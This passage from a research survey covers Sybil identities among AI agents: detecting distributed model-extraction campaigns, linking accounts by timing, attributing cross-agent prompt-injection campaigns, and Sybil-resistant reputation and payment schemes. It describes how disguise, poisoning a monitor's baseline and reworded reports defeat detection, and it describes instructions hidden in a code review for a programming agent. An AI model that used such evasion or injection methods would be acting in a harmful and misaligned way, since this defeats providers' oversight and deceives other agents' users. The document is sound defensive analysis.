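| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

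Monitors that looked at one account at a time caught at most 1% of campaigns in the development weeks, the only weeks on which Khilar tested them. Comparing accounts therefore works much better when the campaign is undisguised. Hollowed selection also caught 96% of disguised campaigns in larger samples that included less active accounts, while the other two versions still caught none. The false alarm rate was nearly twice the intended 1%.

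Disguise may make the stolen answers less useful. Khilar trained a small AI model that initially solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points after training on answers to 3,000 undisguised queries, but by at most 4.4 points with answers from any campaign that evaded every version of the monitor. The evidence is weak because 4.4 points is about 18 problems out of 400. Another model that already had the skill gained nearly 10 points from 100 queries, whether or not the campaign was disguised.

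The monitor also learns what is normal from past traffic, which a patient operator can influence. In one test of this weakness, detection by hollowed selection fell from 98% to 32%. Khilar considers the weakness the most serious threat to every version.

An alarm rarely identifies the whole campaign. In the development weeks, at least 94% of the accounts the original version flagged were colluding, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the colluders, or 6 to 15 accounts out of 50. Under a cap of 100 queries a day, linking 15 of a principal's 50 accounts reduces its allowance from 5,000 queries to 3,600.

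### Finding 50 accounts in a large population

The colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these samples. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 colluders would be 0.05% of the total. When Khilar tested shares of 2.5% or below, no version had both an acceptable false-alarm rate and a useful detection rate.

The main difficulty is choosing which accounts to compare. In populations assembled from different weeks, the original version of the monitor caught every campaign when colluders were 20% of the accounts and none when they were 0.5%, even with a threshold chosen using the test data. The actual group of 50 colluders would have exceeded the threshold at every population size if the monitor had picked it. But the monitor can't try every group, because there are more than 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 accounts from 10,000.

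Knowing some of the accounts already helps greatly. Starting from 30% of the colluders, Khilar added the 50 accounts with the most similar profiles and recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign, in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. In the example above, the provider would go from 15 linked accounts to at least 48, and the principal's allowance would fall from 3,600 queries to 300 or less. However, only 35 colluders were left to find, so at least 15 of the 50 added accounts were innocent. Khilar also set the campaign's size in the method, which a real provider wouldn't know.

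One alternative is to test the traffic as a whole. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare batches of 1,500 queries with past traffic. Their test caught 59% of batches in which 5% of the queries came from an attacker, and 94% when the attacker's share was 10%, with false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary batches. However, an alarm doesn't identify the accounts responsible. On WildChat, Khilar found that this kind of test raised false alarms 11.6% of the time. Liu and colleagues drew their ordinary test queries from the same collections as their reference queries, while Khilar's came from later weeks, when people were asking about different things.

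### Innocent accounts among 100,000

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to one principal, and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts. The monitor will flag about 1,000 innocent accounts. Even if it also flags all 50 linked accounts, they will make up less than 5% of the total flagged. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban about 20 innocent accounts for each linked one.

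Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 innocent accounts flagged, so a third of the flagged accounts would be correctly identified. Reducing it to 0.01% would raise that share to about 83%.

The 1% in this example is a share of accounts, whereas Khilar's false-alarm rate is a share of the samples tested. The two can differ greatly because an alarm usually names only a few accounts. Khilar estimates that the version checking up to 20 groups would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week in a population of 100,000. If it also found all 50 colluders, 24% of the flagged accounts would be colluders, but the tests on large populations give little reason to expect it to find them all.

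Other evidence can make the same monitor far more useful. If payment records first narrow the search to 500 accounts that include all 50, a 1% error rate means wrongly flagging only four or five innocent customers. More than 90% of the flagged accounts are then among the 50.

### Mistaking customers for a campaign

Companies often test an AI model by running it through a standard set of questions, and may use several accounts to finish sooner. As the table shows, the monitor flagged honest maths tests from ten accounts as often as it flagged undisguised distillation. Tests that covered many subjects triggered the original version of the monitor in only 2% to 7% of development weeks, because their questions had less in common.

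Khilar also simulated a more direct check, in which the provider slows down a flagged group at random times and watches whether its work moves to other accounts. Because the times are random, ordinary changes in traffic are unlikely to match them repeatedly. The check caught every simulated campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of honest teams whose accounts took over from one another. It would take 12 weeks and slow the service for any innocent customers in the group.

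The harm from wrongly merging two customers depends on what the provider does next. If it caps each customer at 100 queries a day, the two would have to share 100. If it bills them together, one may receive the other's charges, and if it bans one for misuse, both lose the service. In the data market described earlier, false links increased the attacker's payment.

Mistakes can also spread through a chain of links. If a provider links A to B and B to C, it treats A and C as one principal, even with no direct evidence of a connection between them. A single false link between a group of 40 accounts and a group of 60 makes the provider hold all 100 responsible for one another's behaviour. Khilar recommends treating an alarm as a reason for human review, which is sensible because honest customers often cause alarms.

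### Taking turns

Timing may link accounts even when their queries contain nothing unusual. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, uses only the times when each request arrives and its answer ends. A dispatcher is the program that decides which account sends the next request.

Suppose eight copies of a program, called workers, share 40 accounts. Each worker waits for an answer before it sends another request, so the accounts together never have more than eight requests in progress. That total stays fairly steady because a worker that finishes on one account soon starts on another. The total for 40 independent customers' accounts would fluctuate more.

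Khilar measures this by dividing the variance of the total number of requests in progress by the sum of the variances for the individual accounts. The ratio is 1 for independent accounts. If *K* workers are each busy a fraction *p* of the time and choose among *M* accounts at random, the variance of the total is *Kp*(1 − *p*), while the individual variances add up to *Kp*(1 − *p*/*M*). The ratio is therefore

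*R* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/*M*).

With workers busy 80% of the time and 40 accounts, *R* is about 0.2.

As with topic profiles, the method works best when the provider already knows some of the accounts. On a test server with 742 accounts, Khilar started from 20% of a pool and ranked all the other accounts by how well their timing fitted. After 20 minutes, a random account from the pool ranked above a random outsider 92% to 100% of the time for four kinds of pool. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, called AUC. Other dispatchers left weaker patterns, with scores of 64% to 81%.

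Even with a high AUC, many innocent accounts can rank near the top of a large list. At an AUC of 95%, about 5,000 of 100,000 unrelated accounts would, on average, rank above a given account from the pool.

One of the pools with the clearest pattern belonged to a simulated company that shared its work among ten accounts. The method ranked its accounts perfectly and gave the pool the same classification as a distillation campaign. Khilar concludes that "timing shows that accounts share machinery, not why". In records from a real AI service, the method also found groups of 46 and 56 accounts that appeared to take turns, but Khilar couldn't tell from the timing who ran them or why. Khilar also proves that some ways of running many accounts produce the same timing as honest use, so no timing test can distinguish them from it.

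### Accounts that keep appearing where ratings are distorted

Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, first measure how far a product's ratings in a given period depart from its usual ratings, without looking at who wrote them. They subtract the difference expected by chance, so that the resulting distortion averages zero in ordinary periods. For each review an account posted, they then add that period's distortion to the account's score. An account with one review in each of two periods, with distortions of 0.4 and 0.3, scores 0.7. If the second period's distortion were −0.1, the account would score 0.3.

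Guo and colleagues added simulated manipulation to real Amazon review histories. Counting reviews was no better than guessing at telling manipulating accounts from equally active honest ones, but the new score reached an AUC of 74%. In another test, they spread the same fake reviews over different numbers of accounts, and AUC rose from 50% to 80% as each account took part in more of the manipulation.

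The method is therefore of little use against accounts that an attacker uses once and discards, a tactic that is more likely when identities are easy to obtain. It can also implicate an honest customer who happens to review several manipulated products. Guo and colleagues say that the distortion alone doesn't establish coordination, intent or responsibility.

### Linking attacks on different agents

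A company may also want to know whether several attacks on its own agents come from the same source. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who hides instructions in a code review that a programming agent will read. Minutes later, reworded versions reach a customer support agent and a data analysis agent that belong to other teams. Each team sees only one suspicious event, but a gateway that handles traffic for all three agents could link the events.

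The researchers compare pairs of sessions by the sequence of tools the agent used, the timing of its actions, and the writing style of the prompt. On calibration data, the best weights were 0.6 for tool use, 0.4 for style and zero for timing. Two sessions with similarities of 0.8 in tool use and 0.5 in style would therefore score 0.68. Timing was uninformative here because the researchers measured pauses within each session, whereas Khilar measured how accounts took turns.

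In a simulated dataset, 15% of the sessions belonged to campaigns, 15% were isolated attacks and 70% were harmless. The method linked sessions from the same campaign with an AUC of 82%. Adapted versions of detectors that judge one session at a time reached at most 52%, so how suspicious each session looks is of little use in telling whether two are related. Weighting tool use and style equally worked as well as the chosen weights, which suggests that the method's performance comes from the information in the records rather than from careful tuning.

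Much of that information was writing style. Park and colleagues gave each simulated attacker two styles and let different attackers share them, then tested whether the method could still tell the attackers apart. The method's AUC fell to 60%. Style alone scored 27%, worse than guessing, because it matched different attackers who wrote alike. Tool use alone scored 69%. On sessions recorded from real agent software, the full method scored 66% to 71%. Park and colleagues recommend using it to choose which sessions an analyst should examine together, but advise against using it to block anyone automatically.

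### Identifying the software behind an attack

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) try to identify an attacking agent's AI model and harness, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its commands. They set up decoy services that appear to hold valuable passwords and keys. To get them, an agent must do things that reveal what it is.

One decoy prompts for the model's name and then requires written records of planned changes. The researchers compare short sequences of characters in this text with those in samples from known models. Another decoy tests the harness by displaying passwords in several formats, because some harnesses hide certain formats from the model. It also delays one answer for 150 seconds to test whether the harness times out.

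On two decoys, the method used both the name an agent declared and its writing, and identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of attacks. Most of this accuracy came from agents that gave their real name. With the writing alone, the method was right 36% to 54% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. On the decoy for harnesses, it identified the right harness out of four in 92% of attacks.

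When six models were told to give a false name, the share identified by declared name fell from 95% to 8%. The share identified by writing fell only from 81% to 77%, so writing is the more reliable evidence when an attacker tries to hide.

A matching model and harness is still weak evidence of who is responsible for an account. Fifteen models and four harnesses make 60 combinations. If 10,000 operators were spread evenly among them, about 167 would share each one. In practice, popular combinations would have many more. An operator who switched to another model would also look like a new operator.

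## Reputation and payments in markets of AI agents

A buyer in an online market rarely knows who runs a shop, so it relies on ratings from earlier customers. But a rating belongs to an identity, so a seller who can open new identities can leave a bad rating behind. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested how well AI buyers cope with such a seller.

### A simulated market for used cars

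In the experiment, AI models play twelve sellers and twelve buyers of used cars over 50 rounds. Each car is in poor, fair, good or mint condition. The seller knows the condition, but a buyer sees only the description, price and seller's rating for up to five randomly chosen listings. A buyer can buy one car per round, and then votes on whether the description was accurate. A seller's rating is the share of positive votes among the last ten it received.

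One deceptive principal runs *K* of the twelve sellers. These *K* sellers all sell cars in poor condition and claim the condition is better, each in its own writing style. When a seller's rating falls below 0.3, the principal retires that identity and opens a new one, which starts at 0.8. If the starting rating counts as eight positive votes out of ten, an identity can collect at least five negative votes before the principal replaces it, so each new identity allows several fraudulent sales.

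With *K* = 3, the fraudulent sellers took less than 5% of revenue, whichever of three leading AI models played the buyers. With *K* = 9, they took 10% to 17%, far below their 75% share of the sellers, so the buyers avoided most of the fraud. The number of bids also fell, from about ten per round to six. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because if every seller has one listing, a buyer who sees five of the twelve will find no honest seller 16% of the time.

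Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while fraudulent sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but Karten and colleagues report that buyers didn't use this gap systematically. The researchers then warned buyers that some sellers misrepresent their cars, gave them the usual price range for each condition, and told them to weigh the description against the seller's rating and their own past purchases. With six fraudulent sellers, the warning cut fraudulent sellers' share of revenue by about 30% without reducing trade much. Buyers, who had been losing heavily, nearly broke even.

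Karten and colleagues also trained a small 9-billion-parameter model by letting it practise in the market. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%. The rate moved between 87% and 95% during training, so the gain may be partly noise, although the number of fraudulent sellers also rose from three to about seven. The trained buyer still had a fraudulent purchase rate of 11%.

The experiment had only three runs per setting. It covers fraudulent sellers who escape bad ratings, but not ones who buy one another's cars to give themselves good ratings.

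### Ratings on an open registry

Good ratings are easy to fake under ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains that launched on Ethereum in January 2026. One registry gives each agent an identity, and another stores its ratings. A third is meant for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had put it into use by mid-May. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone can rate one except its owner and operators. An owner can get around this restriction by rating from a new wallet, an address that holds digital money. Each identity is a token that its owner can sell, so a newcomer can buy an agent that already has good ratings.

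Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined more than 170,000 agents registered on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of the agents had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

The registry's built-in score is a plain average, and a single rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Limiting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 helps less than one might expect. To raise the average of *n* ratings from *m* to a target *t*, an attacker needs

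*n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more to reach 90. The median agent needed only one, which cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments, or 259 times the cost of the attack. Using the median rating instead of the average would force an attacker to supply about half of all ratings, but half is still cheap at these prices.

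Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as likely Sybil identities if their wallets had received their first money from a common source. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings would leave 16%, 78% and 87% of the rated agents on these blockchains, respectively, with no ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings, and the 45 flagged reviewers wrote 96% of them.

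Accounts funded from the same source may act for different principals. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that manages wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one treasury, as an attacker would. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some flagged reviewers may therefore be automated services that rate every agent from a template. Even so, their ratings are weak evidence of quality, because at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain included no proof of a payment or a completed task.

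Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry limit influence per principal instead of per address. The registry would group reviewers by shared funding or verified identity, cap each group's influence, and extend the ban on rating one's own agent to everyone in the owner's group. Like other forms of principal accounting, this risks false links, here between strangers who use the same wallet company.

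### The limits of a universal score

A better scoring formula can't solve the problem by itself. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, represent a community as a fixed graph of identities and their dealings. A reputation function is symmetric if an identity's score depends only on its place in the graph, not its name. Cheng and Friedman prove that no symmetric reputation function resists Sybil identities.

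An attacker can exploit symmetry by copying the whole network. If the best-rated seller belongs to a network of 1,000 identities, the attacker creates 1,000 more and reproduces every link among them. The network then has two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give the copy of the best seller the same score as the original. This argument assumes that the attacker can freely create identities and links between them. It also excludes functions that give everyone the same score, which attackers can't manipulate but which don't help buyers choose a seller.

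The solution is to calculate each reputation score from the viewpoint of the participant who asks for it. An attacker can create identities that copy the asker's position in the network, but the calculation still starts from the real asker. *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Lui, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) compared two versions of a score based on how soon a random walk through the network reaches a participant. Attackers could still gain significantly under the universal version, which is the same whoever asks, while the personalised version was much more robust.

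### When participants work for one another

Personalised scores have limits too. In file-sharing networks, for example, participants do work for one another, and those who have contributed more get priority. *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems* (Seuken, Tang and Parkes, 2010) shows that Sybil attacks are powerful against accounting mechanisms, the methods that calculate such scores.

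Seuken and Parkes went further in 2011 with a proof that an attacker can obtain work for nothing under any mechanism with three properties:

- **Every contribution counts.** A participant with no connection to the asker gets a positive score once a chain of reported work connects them.
- **Bystanders don't matter.** Adding or removing a participant who has no dealings leaves everyone else's score unchanged.
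- **Names don't matter.** Swapping the labels of other participants doesn't change the scores that go with their positions.

In the attack, a principal does an hour of work for an honest participant. The principal then creates a Sybil identity and reports that this identity did an hour of work for the principal. The chain of reports gives the Sybil identity a positive score. If the score is high enough, the honest participant does an hour of work for the Sybil identity.

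*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) identifies a flaw in this proof. The proof assumes the attack requires no work, but the principal worked for an hour at the start and received an hour of work in return. Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction.

Stannat and colleagues restored the impossibility result by adding the property that the scores of earlier identities don't fall when one more identity reports having worked for the principal. The principal can then create 100 Sybil identities, each with a false report of one hour, and collect 100 hours of work for the single hour it contributed, again assuming that each score is high enough to earn an hour's work. A chain of identities that each claim to have worked for the previous one has a similar effect on the scores.

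They also give conditions that prevent unlimited gains. Nobody may have a positive score without a chain of work that leads back to the asker, and trust passed along a chain can't exceed its weakest link. Identities attached side by side to the same participant must share no more credit than one of them would get alone, and the scores along an endless chain must add up to a finite total. Further limits apply when several paths lead to the same identity. Under these conditions, an attacker's total reputation can't exceed a fixed multiple of what it earned by honest work, though the multiple can be greater than one. The conditions also restrict honest participants, because someone with 100 genuine helpers can pass on no more credit to all of them combined than to one alone.

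The work also shows a weakness in scores based on maximum flow, the most trust that can pass through the network from the asker to an identity. No Sybil identity can score higher than the attacker's original identity, but 100 of them can each score just as high, so their combined score can grow with the number of identities.

### Trust as flow from the buyer

Suppose a buyer has paid a translation service $10, and an attacker owns a new shop and 100 wallets. The buyer treats each past payment as a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid, and rates the shop by how much could flow from the buyer to it. Flow can go from the buyer to the translation service, then to another customer of that service, and then to any shop that customer has paid. The table shows what the attacker can achieve, ignoring transaction fees.

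| What the attacker's wallets pay | Money that leaves the attacker | Flow from the buyer to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wallets pay the shop $1,000 each | $0 | $0 |
| One of them also pays the translation service $3 | $3 | $3 |
| Three of them pay the translation service $1 each instead | $3 | $3 |
| One of them pays the translation service $50 | $50 | $10 |

The wallets' $100,000 in payments to the shop achieve nothing by themselves, because the money never leaves the attacker and no pipe connects the buyer to the wallets. Once the wallets pay the translation service, the flow equals the total they pay it, up to $10, however the attacker divides the payments. The limit is $10 because all the flow must pass through the buyer's own payment, which the attacker can't change.

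In general, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut, which is the set of links with the lowest total capacity whose removal would separate the buyer from the shop. An attacker can't enlarge a cut by adding identities or payments on its own side. SybilGuard relies on a similar bottleneck, but its links are friendships, which an AI agent may be able to forge through conversation. To enlarge the cut here, the attacker has to spend money outside its own network.

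### What x402 payments reveal

AI agents already produce public payment records through x402, a protocol for buying data and other services online. When an agent requests a paid service, the seller's server replies with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The agent signs an authorisation, and an intermediary called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the transaction fee. Most payments use USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

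Because the facilitator covers the fee, an operator can pay itself millions of times at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million, made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They classified 21% as fictitious because the payer and recipient shared a wallet or belonged to a closed group that only passed money among its members. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. The remaining 15% may have gone to independent sellers, or the researchers may have missed a link between the wallets.

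The fictitious payments made up 54% of the value. Genuine trade was therefore at most $20.3 million, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached an identified service. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two. Payments within a linked group aren't necessarily deceptive, since a wallet company might use them for internal bookkeeping, but they don't show that independent customers like a service. The fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each, so payment counts are cheap to inflate and a poor sign of popularity.

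*Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes ranking x402 services by who pays them. Its method, TraceRank, gives some wallets starting reputation scores and passes reputation from payer to payee. Shi and Joo argue that a few reputable customers then count for more than many unknown ones. Cheng and Friedman's result doesn't rule this out, because the starting scores treat some wallets differently from others. The protection depends on how hard it is for an attacker to get a wallet with a good starting score.

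### Anduin's ratings

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from each buyer's own payments. The researchers collected 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made on 16 blockchains over 157 days. The median payment was one cent. They did the work at Circle, which issues USDC and so benefits if more agents pay this way. Anyone can check the proofs, but independent tests of the performance figures would be valuable.

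Anduin considers a new provider only if one of its customers has also paid a provider that the buyer already uses. Suppose the buyer has paid a familiar service $4. One other customer has paid $8 each to that service and to a new one, and a second customer has paid $1 to each. Ramji and colleagues calculate the new service's rating in three ways:

- **Plain flow** gives 4, because everything must pass through the buyer's $4 payment.
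- **Summed flow** treats each customer separately and adds the results, for 4 + 1 = 5.
- **Amplified flow** multiplies the capacity of the buyer's payment by the number of customers the two services share. This raises it to $8 and gives a rating of 8.

Under all three, an attacker who pays a total of *m* dollars to providers the buyer already uses can't raise its own provider's rating above *m*, however many identities it has. The buyer's total spending also limits plain flow, but plain flow produced tied ratings for 78% of buyers.

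To test the ratings, Ramji and colleagues used 90 days of payments to predict which new provider each of 813 buyers would pay next. They also calculated the minimum cost of putting an attacker's provider at the top of every buyer's list. They compared Anduin with a simple count of customers and with collaborative filtering, which counts only customers who share a provider with the buyer.

| Rating | Correct provider ranked first | Cost of the attack | Cost as a share of the buyers' combined spending |
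|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11.3% |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10.5% |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20.0% |

Amplified flow predicts about as well as collaborative filtering but costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Counting customers predicts badly. It seems even safer from manipulation than amplified flow, but only because an attacker would need to cover 12.8 million transaction fees, which a facilitator might pay instead.

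The 20% is an average across all 813 buyers, and the percentage is much lower for the largest. One buyer had spent $12,612, and the top place on its list cost $291, or 2.3% of that. Reaching the top 25 places on every buyer's list cost $554. The payments also buy real services that the attacker may be able to use or resell.

Anduin calculates each rating separately, so the same payments can promote several providers at once. An attacker with ten providers could fill the first ten places for little more than the price of promoting one. Stannat and colleagues identified this weakness in maximum flow.

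Anduin's guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't control any provider the buyer already uses. Suppose a buyer has paid $1 to a service that secretly belongs to the attacker. The attacker can create 100 customers that each pay $1 to that service and $1 to its new shop. The attacker gets all this money back and loses only the 200 transaction fees, or $3.40 at the researchers' estimate of 1.7 cents each. Summed and amplified flow, the versions that predict best, would both give the shop a rating of 100, while plain flow would give it 1.

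The accuracy figures come from a small and unusual group of buyers. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days, and 813 of those tried a new provider that already had at least two customers. If some of these wallets belong to operators who pay themselves, as Ling and colleagues' findings suggest, the ratings may partly predict which providers a script will have its wallets pay next.

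### AgentValve's limits on payments

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses flow to limit how much buyers can lose. Each participant extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller.

In an example for AgentValve, honest participants extend trust to an attacker through two links of 10 units each. The attacker's identities can extend 1,000 units to one another, but honest buyers can have at most 20 units at risk with them in total. When a buyer pays one of these identities 15 units, AgentValve reserves 15 units of trust, leaving five for all the other identities. The reservation corrects the weakness in maximum flow by applying the limit to the attacker's total instead of to each identity.

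The buyer then reports on the purchase. A good report releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link to the seller, equal in size to the payment. A bad report removes the reserved trust permanently. If the buyer reports nothing before the deadline, the trust becomes available again.

The limit applies to the money at risk at any one moment, not to total losses over time. If buyers fail to notice fraud before the deadline, the attacker can use the same trust again. An attacker with a limit of 20 units could take 1,040 units in a year by carrying out one unnoticed fraud a week. A deceived buyer who leaves a good report also raises the limit. AgentValve is therefore best suited to purchases whose quality a buyer can check quickly.

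Attackers can also pose as buyers and leave false bad reports to destroy trust between honest participants. AgentValve limits the damage by restricting the length of the routes between buyers and sellers. If a route can have up to 16 links, an attacker can destroy at most 15 units of trust for each unit it has paid to honest participants.

These protections also block legitimate payments. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. No route had enough trust for 44 of them, and only 50 succeeded even under the loosest restrictions tested. Nearly all payments succeeded on larger and denser artificial networks. The simplest payment cost 4 to 21 cents in fees on Ethereum, compared with a median x402 payment of one cent, although the fees would be lower on a cheaper blockchain.

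### The cost to honest newcomers

Treating new identities as untrustworthy also penalizes honest newcomers. In Agent Bazaar, the deceptive principal benefits from replacing an identity that has a low rating because every new seller starts at 0.8. If new sellers started at 0.3, the principal would gain little from replacing its identities, but the low rating would make honest new sellers look like known frauds.

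An entry fee can deter fraud if it is at least as large as the profit from one identity. In Agent Bazaar, a car in poor condition is worth about $5,000, while one in mint condition sells for at least $42,500. Using one identity to sell five poor cars as mint at that price would earn a profit of about $187,500, so the fee would have to be about as high. An honest dealer who sells 1,000 cars would pay $187.50 per car, but someone selling a single car would have to pay the whole fee.

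AgentValve makes the fee proportional to what a newcomer can put at risk. A new provider that pays a non-refundable $100 receives $100 of trust from one of the network's founding participants. If it takes $100 from a customer and disappears, it gains nothing. An honest provider pays the same fee but can reuse the trust after each successful sale, and good reports add more. The founding participants must be honest and have limited budgets for admitting newcomers, so AgentValve still depends on a small central authority to choose them.

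Anduin charges no entry fee, but it can't rate a new provider for a buyer until one of the provider's customers has also paid a provider the buyer uses. New buyers have no payment history, so Ramji and colleagues suggest that they start with a curated list. They can then get recommendations after a single payment. An honest provider that doesn't want to wait for customers could create fake ones, as an attacker would, at the same price. The cost of manipulation would then work like an advertising fee, which honest newcomers may also feel pressure to pay.

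## When many agents repeat the same evidence

Some AI systems put a question to several agents and treat agreement as evidence that the answer is right, much as a reputation system counts how many customers vouch for a seller. The Condorcet jury theorem supports this if the agents err independently. If 11 agents each have a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 92% of the time, and larger groups do better. But if all the agents take their answer from the same document, and that document is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many agents there are.

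### Epistemic Sybils and Sybil identities

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, introduces a term for reports that add agreement without adding evidence. Let Θ be the unknown answer to a question and *R* the reports a system already holds. A further report *Z* is an epistemic Sybil if

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0.

The left side, called conditional mutual information, measures how much *Z* adds to what *R* already reveals about Θ. It is zero if someone who knows *R* would have no reason to change their estimate of Θ after reading *Z*.

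Suppose three analysts predict that a firm will default. If one has read the firm's accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers, each prediction can add evidence. If all three only rephrase the same credit-rating report, the second and third predictions add no evidence, even if their arguments sound different.

Sybil identities share a principal, whereas epistemic Sybils repeat evidence. Either can occur without the other:

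| | Independent evidence | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate principals** | Ten laboratories each run their own experiment | Ten news sites rewrite one press release |
| **One principal** | One company reports from weather stations in ten towns | One person posts a rumour under ten names |

A system that counts one report per principal would treat the ten news sites as ten pieces of evidence and the ten weather stations as one. Some discount for the weather stations is reasonable, because their owner could falsify all the readings at once, but discarding nine of the ten readings would lose information.

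Epistemic Sybils can also arise without deception. A program might send one document to five agents for analysis, then wrongly count their agreement as five independent confirmations.

### Copying and corroboration can look identical

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, yes and no, and two agents each have a 70% chance of being right. Both say yes. How likely is yes to be correct?

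- **The second agent copied the first.** The probability is still 70%.
- **The agents judged independently.** The probability is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84.5%.

The system receives the same two reports in both cases. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same probability in both, so it is wrong in at least one. The best compromise, about 77%, is off by seven percentage points in each case. Bara proves that no rule that uses only the reports and the agents' accuracy can avoid this error.

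Such a rule can still be useful on average. If the system knew that half of all such pairs were copies, it could answer 75%, which would be the right figure across many pairs in which both reports are yes. But it would have to learn the copying rate from something other than these reports, and an attacker can raise that rate. Khilar's limit on linking accounts by their queries is similar, because a campaign that behaves exactly like ordinary customers produces the same data.

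### The effective number of reports

Copying is often partial. Two agents who read the same document may make different mistakes, so a second reading can help. Bara models a report's error as the sum of the source's own error, which all its readers share, and the individual reader's error. Let ρ be the share of the error's variance that comes from the source. If readers' errors are independent of one another, *n* reports from one source are worth

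*n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1))

independent reports. This effective number is *n* when ρ is zero and 1 when ρ is 1. The exact formula assumes that errors follow a normal distribution and that every pair of reports is equally correlated.

With 32 reports and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 32/16.5, or about 1.9. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here, because adding reports averages out the readers' errors but not the source's. Another 32 reports from the same source would raise the effective number by only 0.03. Dividing the original 32 equally between two independent sources would raise it to 3.8.

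### An experiment with invented company memos

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies. Each memo gave one division's revenue directly, a second division's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over an earlier figure. The model had to calculate the company's total revenue from these figures. The total implied by each memo's figures differed from the true revenue by a random amount, which represented the source's error.

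The next step combined the agents' estimates into a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. When the calculation treated all reports as independent, the range from a single report contained the true figure for 94.0% of 300 companies, but the range from 32 reports on the same memo did so for only 26.3%. If the reports had been independent, averaging 32 of them would have cut the variance of the error by 97%. Averaging actually cut it by 18%, so the range was far too narrow.

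The range contained the true figure 40.0% of the time when all 16 reports were on one memo and 92.7% of the time when each was on a separate memo, so the number of reports alone was not the problem.

Adjusting for the shared memo kept this share between 85% and 94%. It stayed below 95% because agents often made similar mistakes when they read the same memo. Their reading errors had a correlation of about 0.72. Including this correlation raises the correlation between two reports' total errors from 0.33 to about 0.81, so 32 reports provide only as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Ranges calculated with this second adjustment contained the true figure 94% to 95% of the time. Bara decided to test the second adjustment after seeing the first fall short, but estimated its size from a separate set of companies.

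The documents were synthetic, and the experiment used one small model on one kind of task, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily reduce the problem. If it read every memo perfectly, all its reports on a given memo would be identical, and every report after the first would be an epistemic Sybil.

### Removing reports that look alike

One possible defence is to group reports with similar wording and count each group once. Bara tested this on 200 companies, with four reports on each. The four reports were based on either one memo or four, and their explanations used either similar or varied wording. Changing the wording did not change the revenue estimates.

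Varied wording increased the average number of groups by 1.43, while using four memos instead of one increased it by 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When all four reports came from one memo, varied wording alone made the final range 12.5 percentage points less likely to contain the true revenue. At every similarity threshold, the method either separated about 85% or more of the differently worded pairs from one memo, or merged at least that share of the similarly worded pairs from different memos.

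Bara tested this defence severely by replacing the agents' explanations with template text that ignored what each agent had written, so the wording could contain hardly any trace of the original memo. The result shows that someone who controls the wording can defeat the defence, but not how often it would fail on ordinary reports. A method that compared figures or citations might do better, although an attacker can remove many of those clues too, since an AI agent can reword a report with almost no effort.

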